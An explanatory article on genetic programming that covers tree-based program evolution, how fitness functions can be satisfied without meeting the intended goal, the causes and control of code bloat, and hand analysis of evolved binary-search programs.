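# Genetic programming: evolved programs that are hard to read and fitness functions that are exploited

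## How genetic programming produces a program

Genetic programming (GP) is an automatic search for computer programs. A GP system starts with a population of random programs, runs each one against a test, and builds the next population by copying, recombining and randomly altering the programs that scored well. After enough rounds, called generations, it returns the best program it has found. A person writes the test but not the program, and usually nobody reads any of the programs until the search has finished.

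A program's score on the test is its fitness, and the rule that computes the score is the fitness function. The system chooses which candidate programs to keep and copy based only on this score.

### Programs as trees

Most GP systems store a program as a tree rather than as lines of text. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, popularised this form in a 1992 book that is still the standard reference on tree-based GP.

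The program `x*x + x` can be drawn as a tree with addition at the top and two branches below it. The left branch leads to a multiplication, which has two branches of its own, each ending in an `x`. The right branch ends in another `x`. Operations with branches below them are called functions. The ends of the branches are called terminals, and they can be input variables, constants or commands that take no arguments. Each function or terminal counts as one node, so this program has five, and GP researchers usually measure a program's size in nodes. The computer runs the tree from the bottom up, multiplying first and then adding.

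Functions need not be arithmetic. In *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, Koza and Poli give the example of a robot that has to mop a room full of obstacles, for which the functions might be moving, turning and swishing the mop. The user chooses the functions and terminals before the run, and that choice determines which programs the search can produce.

Trees are convenient because any branch is itself a small working program. A branch from one tree can replace any branch of another, and the resulting program will always run, provided that every function can accept whatever the other functions return. Pasting a random piece of one line of ordinary code into a random place in another rarely produces code that runs.

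Division fails when the divisor is zero, so Koza and Poli use a protected version that returns 1 in that case, even for 0 divided by 0. This prevents programs in the run from crashing on a division, but an evolved formula may not mean quite what a reader would expect from school algebra.

### The loop

According to Koza and Poli, the user of a GP system makes five choices before a run: the terminals, the functions, the fitness function, the run's settings (most importantly population size) and the rule for stopping. After that, the user usually does nothing, but may stop the run early. The loop has hardly changed since Koza's book, and *Minimalist Genetic Programming* (2026) describes the same one.

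Genetic programming starts with a random population of programs. In the simplest method, the system builds each tree from the top, picking functions at random until the tree reaches a maximum depth, and then ends every branch with a random terminal. A common variant allows terminals earlier, which produces trees of more varied shape. Nearly all of these programs perform very badly, but some perform better than others, which is enough for the search to begin.

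The system then runs each program on a set of fitness cases. Each case is one input with its expected output, or one test, that contributes to the score. For a numerical problem, the score is often the total error over all cases, so a lower score is better.

Selection picks the parents of the next generation. The usual method is a tournament, in which the system draws a few programs at random and the one with the best score becomes a parent. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, a 2025 text on the search for formulas that fit data, cites an older finding by Thomas Bäck that only a few of the selection methods then available, including tournaments, were useful. The outcome of a tournament depends on which program scored best, not on how large its lead was. Because the draw is random, a mediocre program can win against worse ones, and the best program of a generation is not guaranteed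 to become a parent.

Crossover produces most new programs. The system picks a random node in each of two parents, then replaces the branch at that node in a copy of the first parent with a copy of the second parent's branch. Mutation uses only one parent and replaces a random branch with a new, randomly generated one. The system also copies some programs unchanged into the next generation. Koza and Poli put the usual shares at about 90% for crossover, 8% for plain copying and 1% for mutation, with perhaps another 1% for operations that rearrange a program's subroutines.

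The system repeats these steps until a program scores well enough or the run reaches its generation limit. Koza and Poli describe populations of thousands or millions of programs. Even a modest run of 1,000 programs over 50 generations creates and scores 50,000 programs, of which a person typically looks at one.

### A run small enough to check by hand

Suppose someone wants a program that computes `x*x + x` and specifies it with three fitness cases: the inputs 0, 1 and 2, with expected outputs 0, 2 and 6. The available functions are addition, subtraction and multiplication, and the only terminal is `x`. Each program's score is its total error over the three cases. Four randomly generated starting programs might look like this.

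| Program | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 2 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x+x` | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| `x*x` | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| `x` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| `x-x` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

`x+x` leads partly by coincidence, since it is right at x = 1 only because 1 times 1 is 1. Suppose two tournaments select `x+x` and `x*x` as the parents. Crossover replaces one leaf of `x+x` with the whole of `x*x`, producing the child `(x*x)+x`. Its outputs are 0, 2 and 6, so its error is zero and the run stops.

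That took some luck, but not much. Each parent has three nodes, so there are nine possible pairs of cut points, all equally likely if the system picks nodes uniformly. Two pairs produce the solution, four swap one `x` for another and leave `x+x` unchanged, two produce a bare `x` with error 5, and one reproduces `x*x`. Crossover uses no information about what either parent lacks, so useful children are identified only afterwards, by their scores.

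Koza and Poli work through a similar example, with the target `x*x + x + 1` over the range from −1 to 1. Their run also reaches a perfect solution after one generation, which they call atypical.

### What the score leaves out

Selection uses only a program's fitness score. *Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution* (2025) represents each member of the population as a pair (t, f(t)), where t is a tree and f(t) is its fitness, a single real number. Crossover and mutation operate on t, and a tournament compares values of f(t).

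Now consider three programs that the little run above could have produced.

- `(x*x)+x`, with 5 nodes
- `(x*x)+(x+(x-x))`, with 9 nodes
- `x*x*x - x*x - x*x + x + x + x`, with 19 nodes

All three programs return 0, 2 and 6 on the fitness cases, so each has an error of zero, and the loop would stop at whichever it found first. The 9-node program is correct but contains a useless `x-x`. The 19-node program is wrong for every value of x except the three in the test. At x = 3, for example, it returns 18 where the user wanted 12.

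The user wanted a program that computes `x*x + x`, but gave the system three numbers to match instead of that formula. Koza and Poli write that the fitness measure "implicitly specifies the search's desired goal". In their example, the goal is a circuit that amplifies a signal, and only the fitness function can direct the search to that circuit rather than one that suppresses the signal's low frequencies or computes its square root.

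An extra fitness case at x = 3 would eliminate the 19-node program but not every wrong program, and there is a limit to how many cases anyone can add. Lissovoi and Oliveto (2019), in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*, point out that testing a program on all possible inputs is impractical or impossible in most applications, either because there are too many inputs or because nobody knows the right outputs for most of them. The score therefore nearly always measures only a sample of the behaviour the user cares about.

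The loop also doesn't reward code that a person can follow. Koza and Poli's example run shows this from the first generation. The best of their four random programs is equivalent to `x+1`, but its tree contains `(x+1)-0`. Because it is the fittest, the system copies it into the next generation with the pointless subtraction intact. Another program computes `x` as `x` times the difference between −1 and −2. A mutation then replaces a constant 2 with `x` divided by `x`, which is always 1 under protected division, and the mutated program's error falls from 1.67 to 1.00. Koza and Poli say the example is contrived, and anyone could tidy up programs this small in a minute. But a programmer would have deleted the zero without thinking, and GP has no step that removes such code.

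Without controls on size, programs tend to grow during a run with no matching gain in fitness, which GP researchers call bloat. A designer can add a size penalty, known as parsimony pressure, to the fitness function, and most systems also impose an upper limit on size. Both measures act on length, but a short program can still be hard to understand.

### Where the method came from

McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, trace the idea to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1948 of a "genetical or evolutionary search". In 1950 he compared the structure of a learning machine to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. McDermott and O'Reilly remark that he did not envisage a computational fitness function. Genetic programming later replaced the experimenter with such a function, which lets it evaluate many programs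 but also means that nobody is watching as it does so.

In the 1960s Lawrence Fogel evolved finite state machines, which are simple abstract devices that move between a fixed set of states. McDermott and O'Reilly think this probably counts as the first successful genetic programming. John Holland's genetic algorithms, described in his 1975 book, applied selection, crossover and mutation to strings of symbols that encode a solution. In 1985 Nichael Cramer used trees instead of strings and evolved a program that multiplies, in a small language he had made for the purpose.

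Koza is still credited with founding the modern field. McDermott and O'Reilly list the exchange of branches between trees among his key innovations, along with a large collection of test problems, such as fitting formulas to data, logic functions and simple robot control. He also kept mutation to a minimum so that readers could see that the results did not come from random search. Koza and Poli list 36 results from genetic programming that they count as competitive with human work, by criteria such as whether the result would qualify for a patent. Several are quantum algorithms.

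Since then researchers have used the loop in a number of settings, three of which matter most here.

In the original setting for genetic programming, the user supplies input-output examples and hopes to evolve a program that also gives the right output for other inputs. Koza's 1992 book is the reference point for this setting, and the `x*x + x` run is an example of it.

**Repair of existing code against a test suite.** This setting dates from work around 2010 by Westley Weimer and colleagues, whose GenProg is the best-known system of its kind. The search starts from a human-written program that contains a bug. The system makes small edits to the code, and each candidate's fitness depends on which tests it passes.

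In **LLM-guided evolution**, a large language model (LLM) trained on large amounts of text and code proposes the changes that random crossover and mutation would otherwise make. An automatic score still determines which programs survive. This approach emerged in the 2020s. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a prominent example, and *Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution* uses LLMs to evolve decision trees.

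### Two problems that make each other worse

Genetic programming has had two problems since the 1990s, both caused by what the fitness function does not measure. The evolved programs are hard to understand, even when the underlying algorithm is small. Some also exploit the fitness function, scoring well without meeting the intended goal.

Unreadable code and exploited fitness functions are harder to deal with together than separately. An unreadable program that does its job is mainly a nuisance to whoever maintains it, and a competent programmer would quickly spot an exploit in ten plain lines. But an exploit passes the automatic test by definition, so running the same test again will never expose it. Held-out tests, which are used only to judge the result of the search, will catch some exploits. If a program passes those as well, reading the code, however hard that is, may be the only way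 left to find out what it really does.

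## Why evolved programs fill up with code that does nothing

The 9-node program from the small run, `(x*x)+(x+(x-x))`, computes the right formula but contains an `x-x` that adds nothing. GP researchers call code that has no effect on a program's output an intron. They took the word from genetics, where it means a stretch of a gene that the cell cuts out before making a protein. Timmis, Amos and colleagues, in *Going Back to our Roots*, identify introns as the main source of growth in evolved programs and describe that growth as ubiquitous.

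### Code that never runs and code that runs for nothing

Some introns never run. In the program `if x*x < 0 then B else x*x + x`, where B stands for any branch, the computer never reaches B because the square of a real number is never negative. Lissovoi and Oliveto give the same kind of example and point out that such branches hinder the search, because a mutation inside one cannot change what the program does and so cannot improve it.

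Other introns run every time. In `x*x + x + (x-x)*B`, the computer works out B and then multiplies it by zero. Protected division can also make B irrelevant, since `B/(x-x)` equals 1 whatever B is. Code like this uses computing time on every fitness case, and a reader can't find it by checking which parts of the program execute.

The `x-x` and the B in these examples are both introns, but crossover can replace any part of B, or all of it, without changing the program's output. If it replaces one `x` in `x-x` with `x*x`, the expression no longer always equals zero and the program gives wrong outputs. This difference matters for the oldest explanation of bloat.

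A useless fragment can survive because selection copies whole programs, as with the `(x+1)-0` in Koza and Poli's run. Researchers saw the same effect in genetic algorithms on strings of bits, where poor pieces of a solution became attached by coincidence to good ones beside them, according to *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024). This explains why useless code stays in a population, but not why programs keep getting bigger.

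Not all growth is bloat, because the random programs at the start of a run are small and some problems need larger ones. Researchers in the early 1990s were puzzled by a different pattern, in which average program size stayed roughly flat for some generations and then climbed rapidly while fitness barely changed.

### Four explanations

The oldest explanation is that introns protect working code. William Langdon's *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) traces the idea to Andrew Singleton, whom Walter Tackett credited with it in a 1994 thesis. Suppose `x*x + x` competes with `x*x + x + (x-x)*B`, where B has 990 nodes. Both programs return the same outputs, so they have the same fitness. Crossover cuts a copy of each at a random node. Every node of the short program is working code, and most changes to it do damage. Only 10 of the long program's 1,000 nodes lie outside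 B, so 99% of cuts leave its output unchanged. Its children mostly inherit its fitness and size, while many of the short program's children fail.

This argument doesn't depend on crossover. In 1995 Nicholas McPhee and Justin Miller argued more generally that a program succeeds in evolution partly by having children that behave as it does, so any code that makes accurate copying more likely will spread. Wolfgang Banzhaf and Langdon tested a simplified version in 2002, using a model that tracked only a program's fitness, the size of its working code and the size of its introns. Mutation was equally likely to lengthen or shorten the code, yet the effects were very similar to those in real GP runs. The model had no trees, so it could not show whether an intron's position matters.

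More direct evidence comes from *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, which cites an earlier observation that pruning the introns in every generation made GP perform significantly worse. This is hard to explain unless introns do something useful during the search, and protection is the obvious candidate.

Protection has diminishing returns. Going from 10% of nodes exposed to 1% prevents a good deal of damage to a program's children, but going from 1% to 0.1% prevents very little. If protection were the only cause, growth should slow as trees get large.

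Terence Soule and James Foster proposed **removal bias** in 1998. They observed that inactive code tends to sit low in a tree, where branches are small. In a full binary tree of 15 nodes, the average branch has about 3.3 nodes, including the node at its top. Suppose the only inactive code is a 3-node branch at the bottom. A random cut inside it removes 1.7 nodes on average, and crossover with a tree of the same shape inserts 3.3. The child is therefore 1.6 nodes larger than its parent on average, and exactly as fit. Cuts higher up remove more code, but they hit working code and usually make the child less fit, so selection tends to discard the children that shrank.

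This explains early growth better than very large trees. Once introns make up nearly the whole tree, the average inactive branch is not much smaller than the average branch, and the advantage becomes small relative to the size of the program.

Langdon and Riccardo Poli gave a more abstract reason in 1997, which is that there are more large programs than small ones. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and the single terminal `x` can form 18 different trees of 5 nodes, 1,134 trees of 9 nodes and about 96 million trees of 19 nodes. Two of the 5-node trees compute `x*x + x`, as do 65 of the 9-node trees, nearly all of which contain surplus code. Langdon and Poli argued that above a certain size the distribution of fitness hardly changes with length, so the number of programs with any given fitness keeps rising as length increases. A search that moves randomly among equally fit programs will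 therefore reach longer and longer ones. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* makes the related point that a given behaviour has a shortest program but no longest one, since it is always possible to add another intron.

GP builds new programs by crossover from the programs it already has, rather than drawing them evenly from the set of all possible programs. On average, crossover removes as much code as it inserts. A population therefore won't grow just because more large programs are possible than small ones. Selection must also favour the large programs that GP finds.

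**Crossover bias**, an explanation Stephen Dignum and Poli proposed in 2007, starts from that balance. Crossover doesn't change the average program size, but it makes the sizes vary more. For example, two copies of `x*x + x`, each with 5 nodes, have 25 possible pairs of cut points, which produce the following children.

| Size of child | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 7 | 4 |
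| 9 | 3 |

The average size is still 5 nodes, but no smaller program can compute `x*x + x`, so selection will tend to discard the seven smallest children. If it discards only those, the remaining 18 average 6.1 nodes. Crossover then spreads the sizes again, selection discards the small programs, and the average rises further, whether or not the programs contain introns.

Over many generations, crossover produces many tiny programs and a few very large ones. Dignum and Poli derived this distribution for a population in which every program has the same fitness, and experiments confirmed it. According to *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming*, they also showed that bloat occurs when reasonably fit programs have some minimum size, and that it is worse if crossover has time to spread out the sizes before selection begins. The last result is good evidence for this explanation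 because it is a specific prediction that the other explanations don't obviously make.

A later method called operator equalisation, which grew out of this work, controls the distribution of program sizes and produces runs with almost no bloat. This is limited support for the work's explanation of bloat, because controlling program sizes directly should stop bloat whatever causes it.

Timmis and colleagues thought that a consensus on the causes was beginning to emerge, but in 2008 there was still no theory that everyone accepted. The four explanations are compatible. A cut inside an intron can both protect the working code and lengthen the child, while other cuts in the same generation produce tiny programs that fail.

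### The size equation

Poli and McPhee found an equation that any explanation has to satisfy. It assumes that the branch crossover inserts is, on average, as large as the branch it removes. The expected average size of the next generation is then the average size of the selected parents, just as if the system had copied them without crossover.

The equation is simplest under fitness-proportional selection, an alternative to tournaments in which a program's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the population's total fitness. Fitness here is a score where higher is better, unlike the error in the earlier example. A program with twice the average fitness counts twice in the next generation's average size. The expected new average is therefore the mean of size times fitness, divided by mean fitness. Subtracting the current mean size gives

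expected change in mean size = Cov(size, fitness) / mean fitness

The covariance, Cov, measures how much size and fitness vary together. It is the average over the population of (size − mean size) × (fitness − mean fitness), and it is positive if larger programs tend to be fitter.

In a population of four programs with sizes 5, 9, 13 and 17 and fitnesses 1, 2, 3 and 2, the mean size is 11 and the mean fitness is 2. The sizes differ from their mean by −6, −2, 2 and 6, and the fitnesses differ from theirs by −1, 0, 1 and 0. The products are 6, 0, 2 and 0, so the covariance is 8/4 = 2. Dividing by the mean fitness gives 1, so the expected mean size rises from 11 to 12.

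Average size rises in this population mainly because the smallest program is the worst, even though the largest isn't the fittest. This is the situation that crossover bias describes. Protection and removal bias must also work through the covariance between size and fitness. In both, children that keep their parents' fitness tend to be larger than damaged ones.

If every program has the same fitness, the covariance is zero and the equation predicts no growth on average. Individual runs can still drift up or down by chance. The exact formula is different for tournaments, but with size-neutral crossover, mean size is still expected to change only if selection favours some sizes over others.

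*Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (Poli and McPhee, 2008) shows how the equation relates to Price's theorem, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Price's version has a second term for differences between parents and their offspring. When crossover is neutral with respect to size, that term averages zero.

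### Setting a penalty on size

Under parsimony pressure, a program's adjusted fitness is f − c × size, where f is its original fitness and c is the penalty for each node. Most systems use a constant c that someone has to choose.

The size equation gives a way to calculate it. With the penalty in place, the covariance that matters is the one between size and adjusted fitness:

Cov(size, f − c × size) = Cov(size, f) − c × Var(size)

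Var(size) is the variance of size, the average squared difference from the mean. The expected mean size stays constant when the right-hand side is zero, so c must equal Cov(size, f) / Var(size). Poli and McPhee call this covariant parsimony pressure. In the population of four, the squared differences are 36, 4, 4 and 36, so the variance is 20 and c is 2/20 = 0.1.

| Size | Fitness | Chance of selection | Adjusted fitness | New chance |
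|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.5 | 13.9% |
| 9 | 2 | 25.0% | 1.1 | 30.6% |
| 13 | 3 | 37.5% | 1.7 | 47.2% |
| 17 | 2 | 25.0% | 0.3 | 8.3% |

Multiplying each size by its new chance and adding up gives 11, so the expected mean size no longer rises.

The system has to recalculate c in every generation. Suppose the next population has the same four sizes but every program has a fitness of 3. Then c should be zero, because size and fitness no longer vary together. If c stayed at 0.1, the expected mean size would fall from 11 to about 9.9, even though smaller programs were no better at solving the problem.

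Poli and McPhee report that the method tightly controlled average program size in their experiments, even when the target changed during a run. In runs of 500 generations on the 6-multiplexer, a logic problem in which two of six input bits choose which of the other four to output, the method could hold the average at 150 nodes, move it up and down by 50 around that level, raise it by one node per generation, or let it grow freely to 250 and hold it there.

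Any such penalty can harm the search. In the table, the 17-node program was twice as fit as the 5-node program, but after the penalty it is less likely to be selected. If most of its 17 nodes are introns, little is lost. But those nodes could instead be an unfinished part of a better solution, and the penalty is the same either way. Lissovoi and Oliveto write that bloat can also make the search less effective, so a designer has to weigh the harm from the penalty against the harm from bloat.

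A constant c is hard to choose. If it is too small, the population still bloats, and if it is too large, fitness has little effect on selection and the population converges on tiny, useless programs, as Soule described in 1998. Good values depend on the problem and on the available functions and terminals, so a value that worked in one run may fail in the next. Covariant parsimony pressure removes that guesswork, but the user must still choose the average program size. By default, the method holds the average near its starting value, and random starting programs may be too small to solve the problem.

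A gentler method, lexicographic parsimony pressure, favors the smaller program only when two programs are equally fit. A program never loses to a less fit one, but a program that adds a thousand nodes for a tiny gain in accuracy still wins. Pareto parsimony pressure treats fitness and size as separate goals and keeps the programs that no other program beats on both.

Hard limits also have side effects. Many systems replace a child that exceeds the limit with a copy of one of its parents. Parents close to the limit produce oversized children most often, so the system copies them most often, and the population fills with programs just under the limit. Depth limits produce bushy trees, while node-count limits tend to produce long, stringy ones.

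Mathematical results on whether size control harms the search exist only for very simple systems. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) analyses one without crossover, which keeps a single program, makes a few small random changes, and accepts the result if it is no worse. The two test problems, ORDER and MAJORITY, score a tree by its structure without running it. When the system also favoured smaller trees, it pruned redundant leaves whenever there were many of them and still improved fitness easily. Without that preference, trees did bloat, but only by factors that grow like powers of a logarithm, and the search remained efficient. Size control therefore did no harm on these problems, but they have none of the difficulties that might make a longer program a useful intermediate step.

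Shorter programs may also perform better on data outside the fitness cases. *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* adapts the length penalty on the assumption that controlling program length can reduce overfitting, where a formula matches the quirks of its training data. The method looks for overfitting by comparing the population's scores on training data and separate validation data.

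Removing surplus code after the run controls program size without disturbing the search. In *Simplification of genetic programs*, Javed, Gobet and Lane survey methods for doing this, mainly as a way to make programs easier to explain.

### Growth with the limits removed

In 2017, Langdon tested what happens when a run has no size limit and continues far beyond the usual 50 or 100 generations. He used a population of 500 to evolve programs for the 6-multiplexer problem, built from four logic functions. Crossover produced every child, and he scored each program on all 64 possible inputs. Some runs lasted tens of thousands of generations, and the longest reached about 100,000.

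The populations usually found a perfect answer early and kept it for thousands of generations while their trees kept growing. The final programs behaved identically but looked different. Each had the same core of working code next to the root, surrounded by a large, varied mass of code that had no effect. This is the structure one would expect from the protection theory.

Growth eventually stopped when trees became so large that crossover almost never hit the working core, and in many generations every program had the same fitness. Selection was then random, so tree sizes went up and down without a trend, as the size equation predicts. The lack of a trend is also evidence against the idea that populations grow merely because there are more large programs to find, since large programs still vastly outnumbered small ones.

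In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) repeated the test on a numerical problem, where fitness can improve by very small amounts. The target was the polynomial x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x², which can be written exactly as a 19-node tree using the functions in the experiment. The system scored programs by their average error on 48 inputs between −1 and 1 and selected each parent through a tournament of seven programs.

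All ten runs with populations of 4,000 hit a limit of 15 million nodes after 2,323 to 11,750 generations. They did solve the problem in a practical sense. In nine runs the best program was within 0.01 of the target on all 48 inputs, and in the tenth it was that close on 47.

After the first few generations, tree size grew roughly as a power of the generation number. Langdon and Banzhaf fitted exponents between 1.1 and 1.9 for generations 10 to 1,000, so doubling the number of generations made the trees about two to four times as large. In one run, the fitted curve rises from about 140 nodes at generation 10 to about 34,000 at generation 1,000. This growth is fast but much slower than the exponential increase in introns that *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* mentions.

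Smaller populations left memory for larger trees. One run with a population of 500 lasted 111,582 generations before it reached a limit of 400 million nodes. In 30% of those generations, every program had the same fitness. After the run's last improvement, an average of only 0.38 of the 500 programs in each generation were less fit than the rest. Selection pressure had almost disappeared, as the diminishing returns of protection would suggest, but the run was long enough for it to double the average tree size over the remaining 2,819 generations.

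The eleven longest runs used populations of only 48 programs. Four reached a million generations, and the other seven ran out of memory. The largest trees had almost 400 million nodes, which Langdon and Banzhaf described at the time as by far the largest programs yet evolved. In all but one of these runs, programs repeatedly grew past 64 million nodes and then collapsed to much smaller sizes. In the other run, the population settled on a 5-node program that crossover copied for a million generations, so even unlimited crossover doesn't always lead to bloat.

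Very large trees could still improve. In one of the small-population runs, the last improvement came at generation 752,071, in a tree of more than 13 million nodes, and spread through the population within four generations. In the multiplexer runs, by contrast, the score has only 65 possible values and improvement soon ends. Langdon and Banzhaf leave open whether growth on numerical problems would always stop eventually, given enough memory.

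None of the eleven runs with 48 programs solved the problem. In one run, the best program returned 0.0769947 for every input from generation 19 until the run ended at a million generations. That constant was close to the target on only 4 of the 48 inputs. Earlier programs had come close on more inputs, but selection eliminated them because their average error was higher than the constant's. The programs kept growing for hundreds of thousands of generations, into trees of tens of millions of nodes that still returned a single constant.

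## Reading an evolved binary search

Binary search is a good test of how hard evolved code is to read, because most programmers already know how to write it. It finds a number in a sorted list by checking the middle element, discarding the half that can't contain the number, and repeating with the other half. Wolfson, Zakov and colleagues evolved correct versions in 35 separate runs and then tried to work out what the code was doing (*Have Your Spaghetti and Eat it Too*, 2011).

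### A loop with a gap in it

Wolfson and colleagues wrote a loop by hand, and GP only had to evolve the code that fills the gap inside it.

```
M0 := 0
M1 := n - 1
INDEX := 0
repeat a fixed number of times:
    (evolved code)
return INDEX
```

n is the length of the array, and positions start at 0. The evolved code can store numbers in M0 and M1, and the answer is the position in INDEX when the loop ends. The loop cannot exit early, so a program that finds the number on its second pass has to keep the position until the last pass.

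The number of passes determines which algorithms can succeed. The loop runs n times for an unsorted array, enough to check every element, but only log₂ n times, rounded up, for a sorted one. A sorted array of 100 elements gets 7 passes and one of 5,000 gets 13, so a program that checks one element per pass will miss nearly all the elements.

The evolved code can read the number it has to find (KEY), the element at the current position (Array[INDEX]), the three variables, the number of the current pass, and the midpoint of M0 and M1, rounded down (`mid` below). It can assign a value to any of the three variables, compare two numbers, run one instruction after another, choose between two instructions with an `if`, or do nothing. It can't create its own loops or change the pass counter, so every candidate halts.

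Each search has an error, the distance between the position the program returns and the right one. The fitness function combines these errors with the share of searches that hit exactly the right position:

fitness = average error × (1 − 0.5 × share of exact hits)

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. A program that finds 30% of the keys gets a 15% reduction in its average error. Wolfson and colleagues added this bonus because they thought a program with more exact answers could be better even if its other answers were further off. They deliberately left out parsimony pressure, partly because they wanted code of any size to analyse, although trees could be at most ten levels deep.

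### Precautions against cheating

If the test array were 0, 1, 2, 3, a program that returned KEY would score perfectly without searching. To prevent this, Wolfson and colleagues made sure that no key equals a position. A sorted array of length n holds random numbers between n and 100n, while its positions stop at n − 1.

They also generated new random arrays for every generation and found that this led to more general solutions. Fixed test inputs are risky because evolution can adapt to them specifically. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes digital organisms that evolved to recognise the inputs of an unchanging test.

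In the sorted runs, each program faced one array of every length from 2 to 100 and had to find every key in each, a total of 5,049 searches. Shorter arrays would have been faster to test, but the programs that evolved on them did not generalize. No test searched for a key missing from the array. Wolfson and colleagues leave that case to a wrapper that checks whether the returned position holds the key.

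After each run, they tested the best program on random arrays of every length up to 5,000, or up to 500 for unsorted arrays. They also analysed solutions by hand to be more confident in them.

### What the runs produced

There were 50 runs of each kind, with a population of 250 and up to 5,000 generations.

| Task | Perfect runs | Average size of perfect programs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted arrays | 46 | 38 nodes |
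| Sorted arrays | 35 | 116 nodes |
| Sorted arrays, no built-in midpoint | 12 | 92 nodes |

Searching unsorted arrays was easy with these building blocks. In three runs, a perfect program was already present in the random starting population. One evolved solution has only 8 nodes. If the current element is the key, the program changes M1, which has no effect on the answer. Otherwise, it sets INDEX to the number of the current pass. A reader can spot the useless assignment to M1 in a few seconds.

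The sorted runs took much longer, from 29 minutes to 6 days for the successful ones. Their perfect programs ranged from 42 to 244 nodes. Seven of the unsuccessful runs produced programs that failed on one key, usually the first or last in the array, and scored 99.96% on the longer test. These programs would be easy to mistake for correct ones, because a program that misses one key in an array of 5,000 has about an 82% chance of passing a thousand random searches.

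### Fourteen nodes, traced by hand

Wolfson and colleagues simplified one perfect program by hand from 50 nodes to 14. The simplified version is shown below in the notation used here.

```
INDEX := mid
if KEY > Array[INDEX] then
    M0 := mid
    INDEX := M1
else
    M1 := mid
```

Most of this is ordinary binary search. M0 and M1 mark the ends of the interval that may still contain the key, and each pass moves one of them to the midpoint. The odd line, `INDEX := M1`, sets INDEX to the far end of the interval, but the first line of the next pass overwrites that value.

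The array [10, 20, 30, 40] has four elements, so the loop runs twice. To find 40, the program starts with M0 = 0 and M1 = 3. The midpoint, 1.5, rounds down to 1, where the element is 20. Since 40 is larger, M0 becomes 1 and INDEX becomes 3. On the second pass the midpoint is 2, where the element is 30. 40 is larger again, so M0 becomes 2, INDEX stays 3, and the program returns 3 without having compared 40 with the last element.

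| Key | After pass 1 (M0, M1, INDEX) | After pass 2 (M0, M1, INDEX) | Answer | Answer without `INDEX := M1` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| 30 | 1, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | 1, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 2 (wrong) |

The line `INDEX := M1` matters when the interval has shrunk to two neighbouring positions and the key is in the upper one. The midpoint of two neighbours always rounds down to the lower one, so halving never reaches the upper one. Without this line, the program reports 20 and 40 one place too low. Its average error on this array is 0.5 and it finds half the keys, so its fitness is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 instead of zero.

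The line `INDEX := M1` ensures that INDEX equals M1 after every pass. In the `else` branch, both already end up at the old midpoint, and in the other branch this line makes them equal. The program is therefore a binary search that returns the upper end of its interval. A programmer would probably return M1 after the loop, but the hand-written template returns INDEX and the evolved code can't change that.

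Someone tidying up this program could easily delete `INDEX := M1` by mistake, because it looks just like an intron and the next instruction overwrites its result on most passes.

The same step takes 41 nodes in a program from another run.

```
INDEX := mid
if KEY > Array[INDEX] then
    if KEY > Array[INDEX] then
        if KEY > Array[INDEX] then
            if KEY > Array[INDEX] then
                M0 := mid
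            else
                INDEX := mid
        else
            INDEX := M1
        if KEY > Array[INDEX] then
            INDEX := M1
        else
            INDEX := mid
            INDEX := mid
    else
        M1 := mid
else
    M1 := mid
```

This code does exactly what the 14-node program does. It makes the same comparison up to five times. If the first succeeds, the other four must too, because nothing changes KEY or INDEX in between, so the inner `else` branches never run. Of the 27 surplus nodes, 16 repeat the test and 11 are unreachable. The logic is easy to follow, but a reader has to check at each test that INDEX hasn't changed before ignoring the branch below it.

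Wolfson and colleagues acknowledge that the built-in midpoint was a large hint, so they repeated the experiment without it. GP now had to evolve a small function alongside the main program, using M0, M1, the constants 0, 1 and 2, and basic arithmetic. They trained on arrays of 200 to 300 elements because shorter ones tended to produce solutions that didn't generalise. Only 12 of 50 runs succeeded. In every perfect program the new function computed a midpoint, though the rounding varied.

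They cut one of these programs from 58 nodes to 26. It calculates its midpoint as (1 + M0 + M1)/2, which rounds up where the first solution rounded down. The midpoint of two neighbouring positions is therefore the upper one, so the program doesn't need the line `INDEX := M1`, which a reader who had understood the first solution might look for.

### Comparing programs from separate runs

Simplifying every solution by hand takes a long time, so Wolfson and colleagues looked for a way to tell which parts deserve attention. They borrowed an idea from genomics, where a sequence that many species share is more likely to do something important. Similar code that appears in separately evolved programs probably matters too.

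They applied simple clean-up rules, such as deleting `INDEX := INDEX`, to the 35 perfect solutions that had the built-in midpoint. Automatic simplification can go much further than this. After the clean-up, the programs still had between 17 and 175 nodes, and the 41-node fragment above remained.

The system then calculates a distance between every pair of subtrees. A distance of 0 means they behave identically, and 1 means the system found no sign of similarity. (True-or-false expressions have a slightly different scale.) To calculate the distance, the system finds the set of edits with the lowest total weight that turns one subtree into the other. The weights reflect changes in behaviour rather than appearance. For example, the weight for replacing `if B then X else Y` with Z is the average of the distances from X to Z and from Y to Z, since the system has no information about how often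 B is true.

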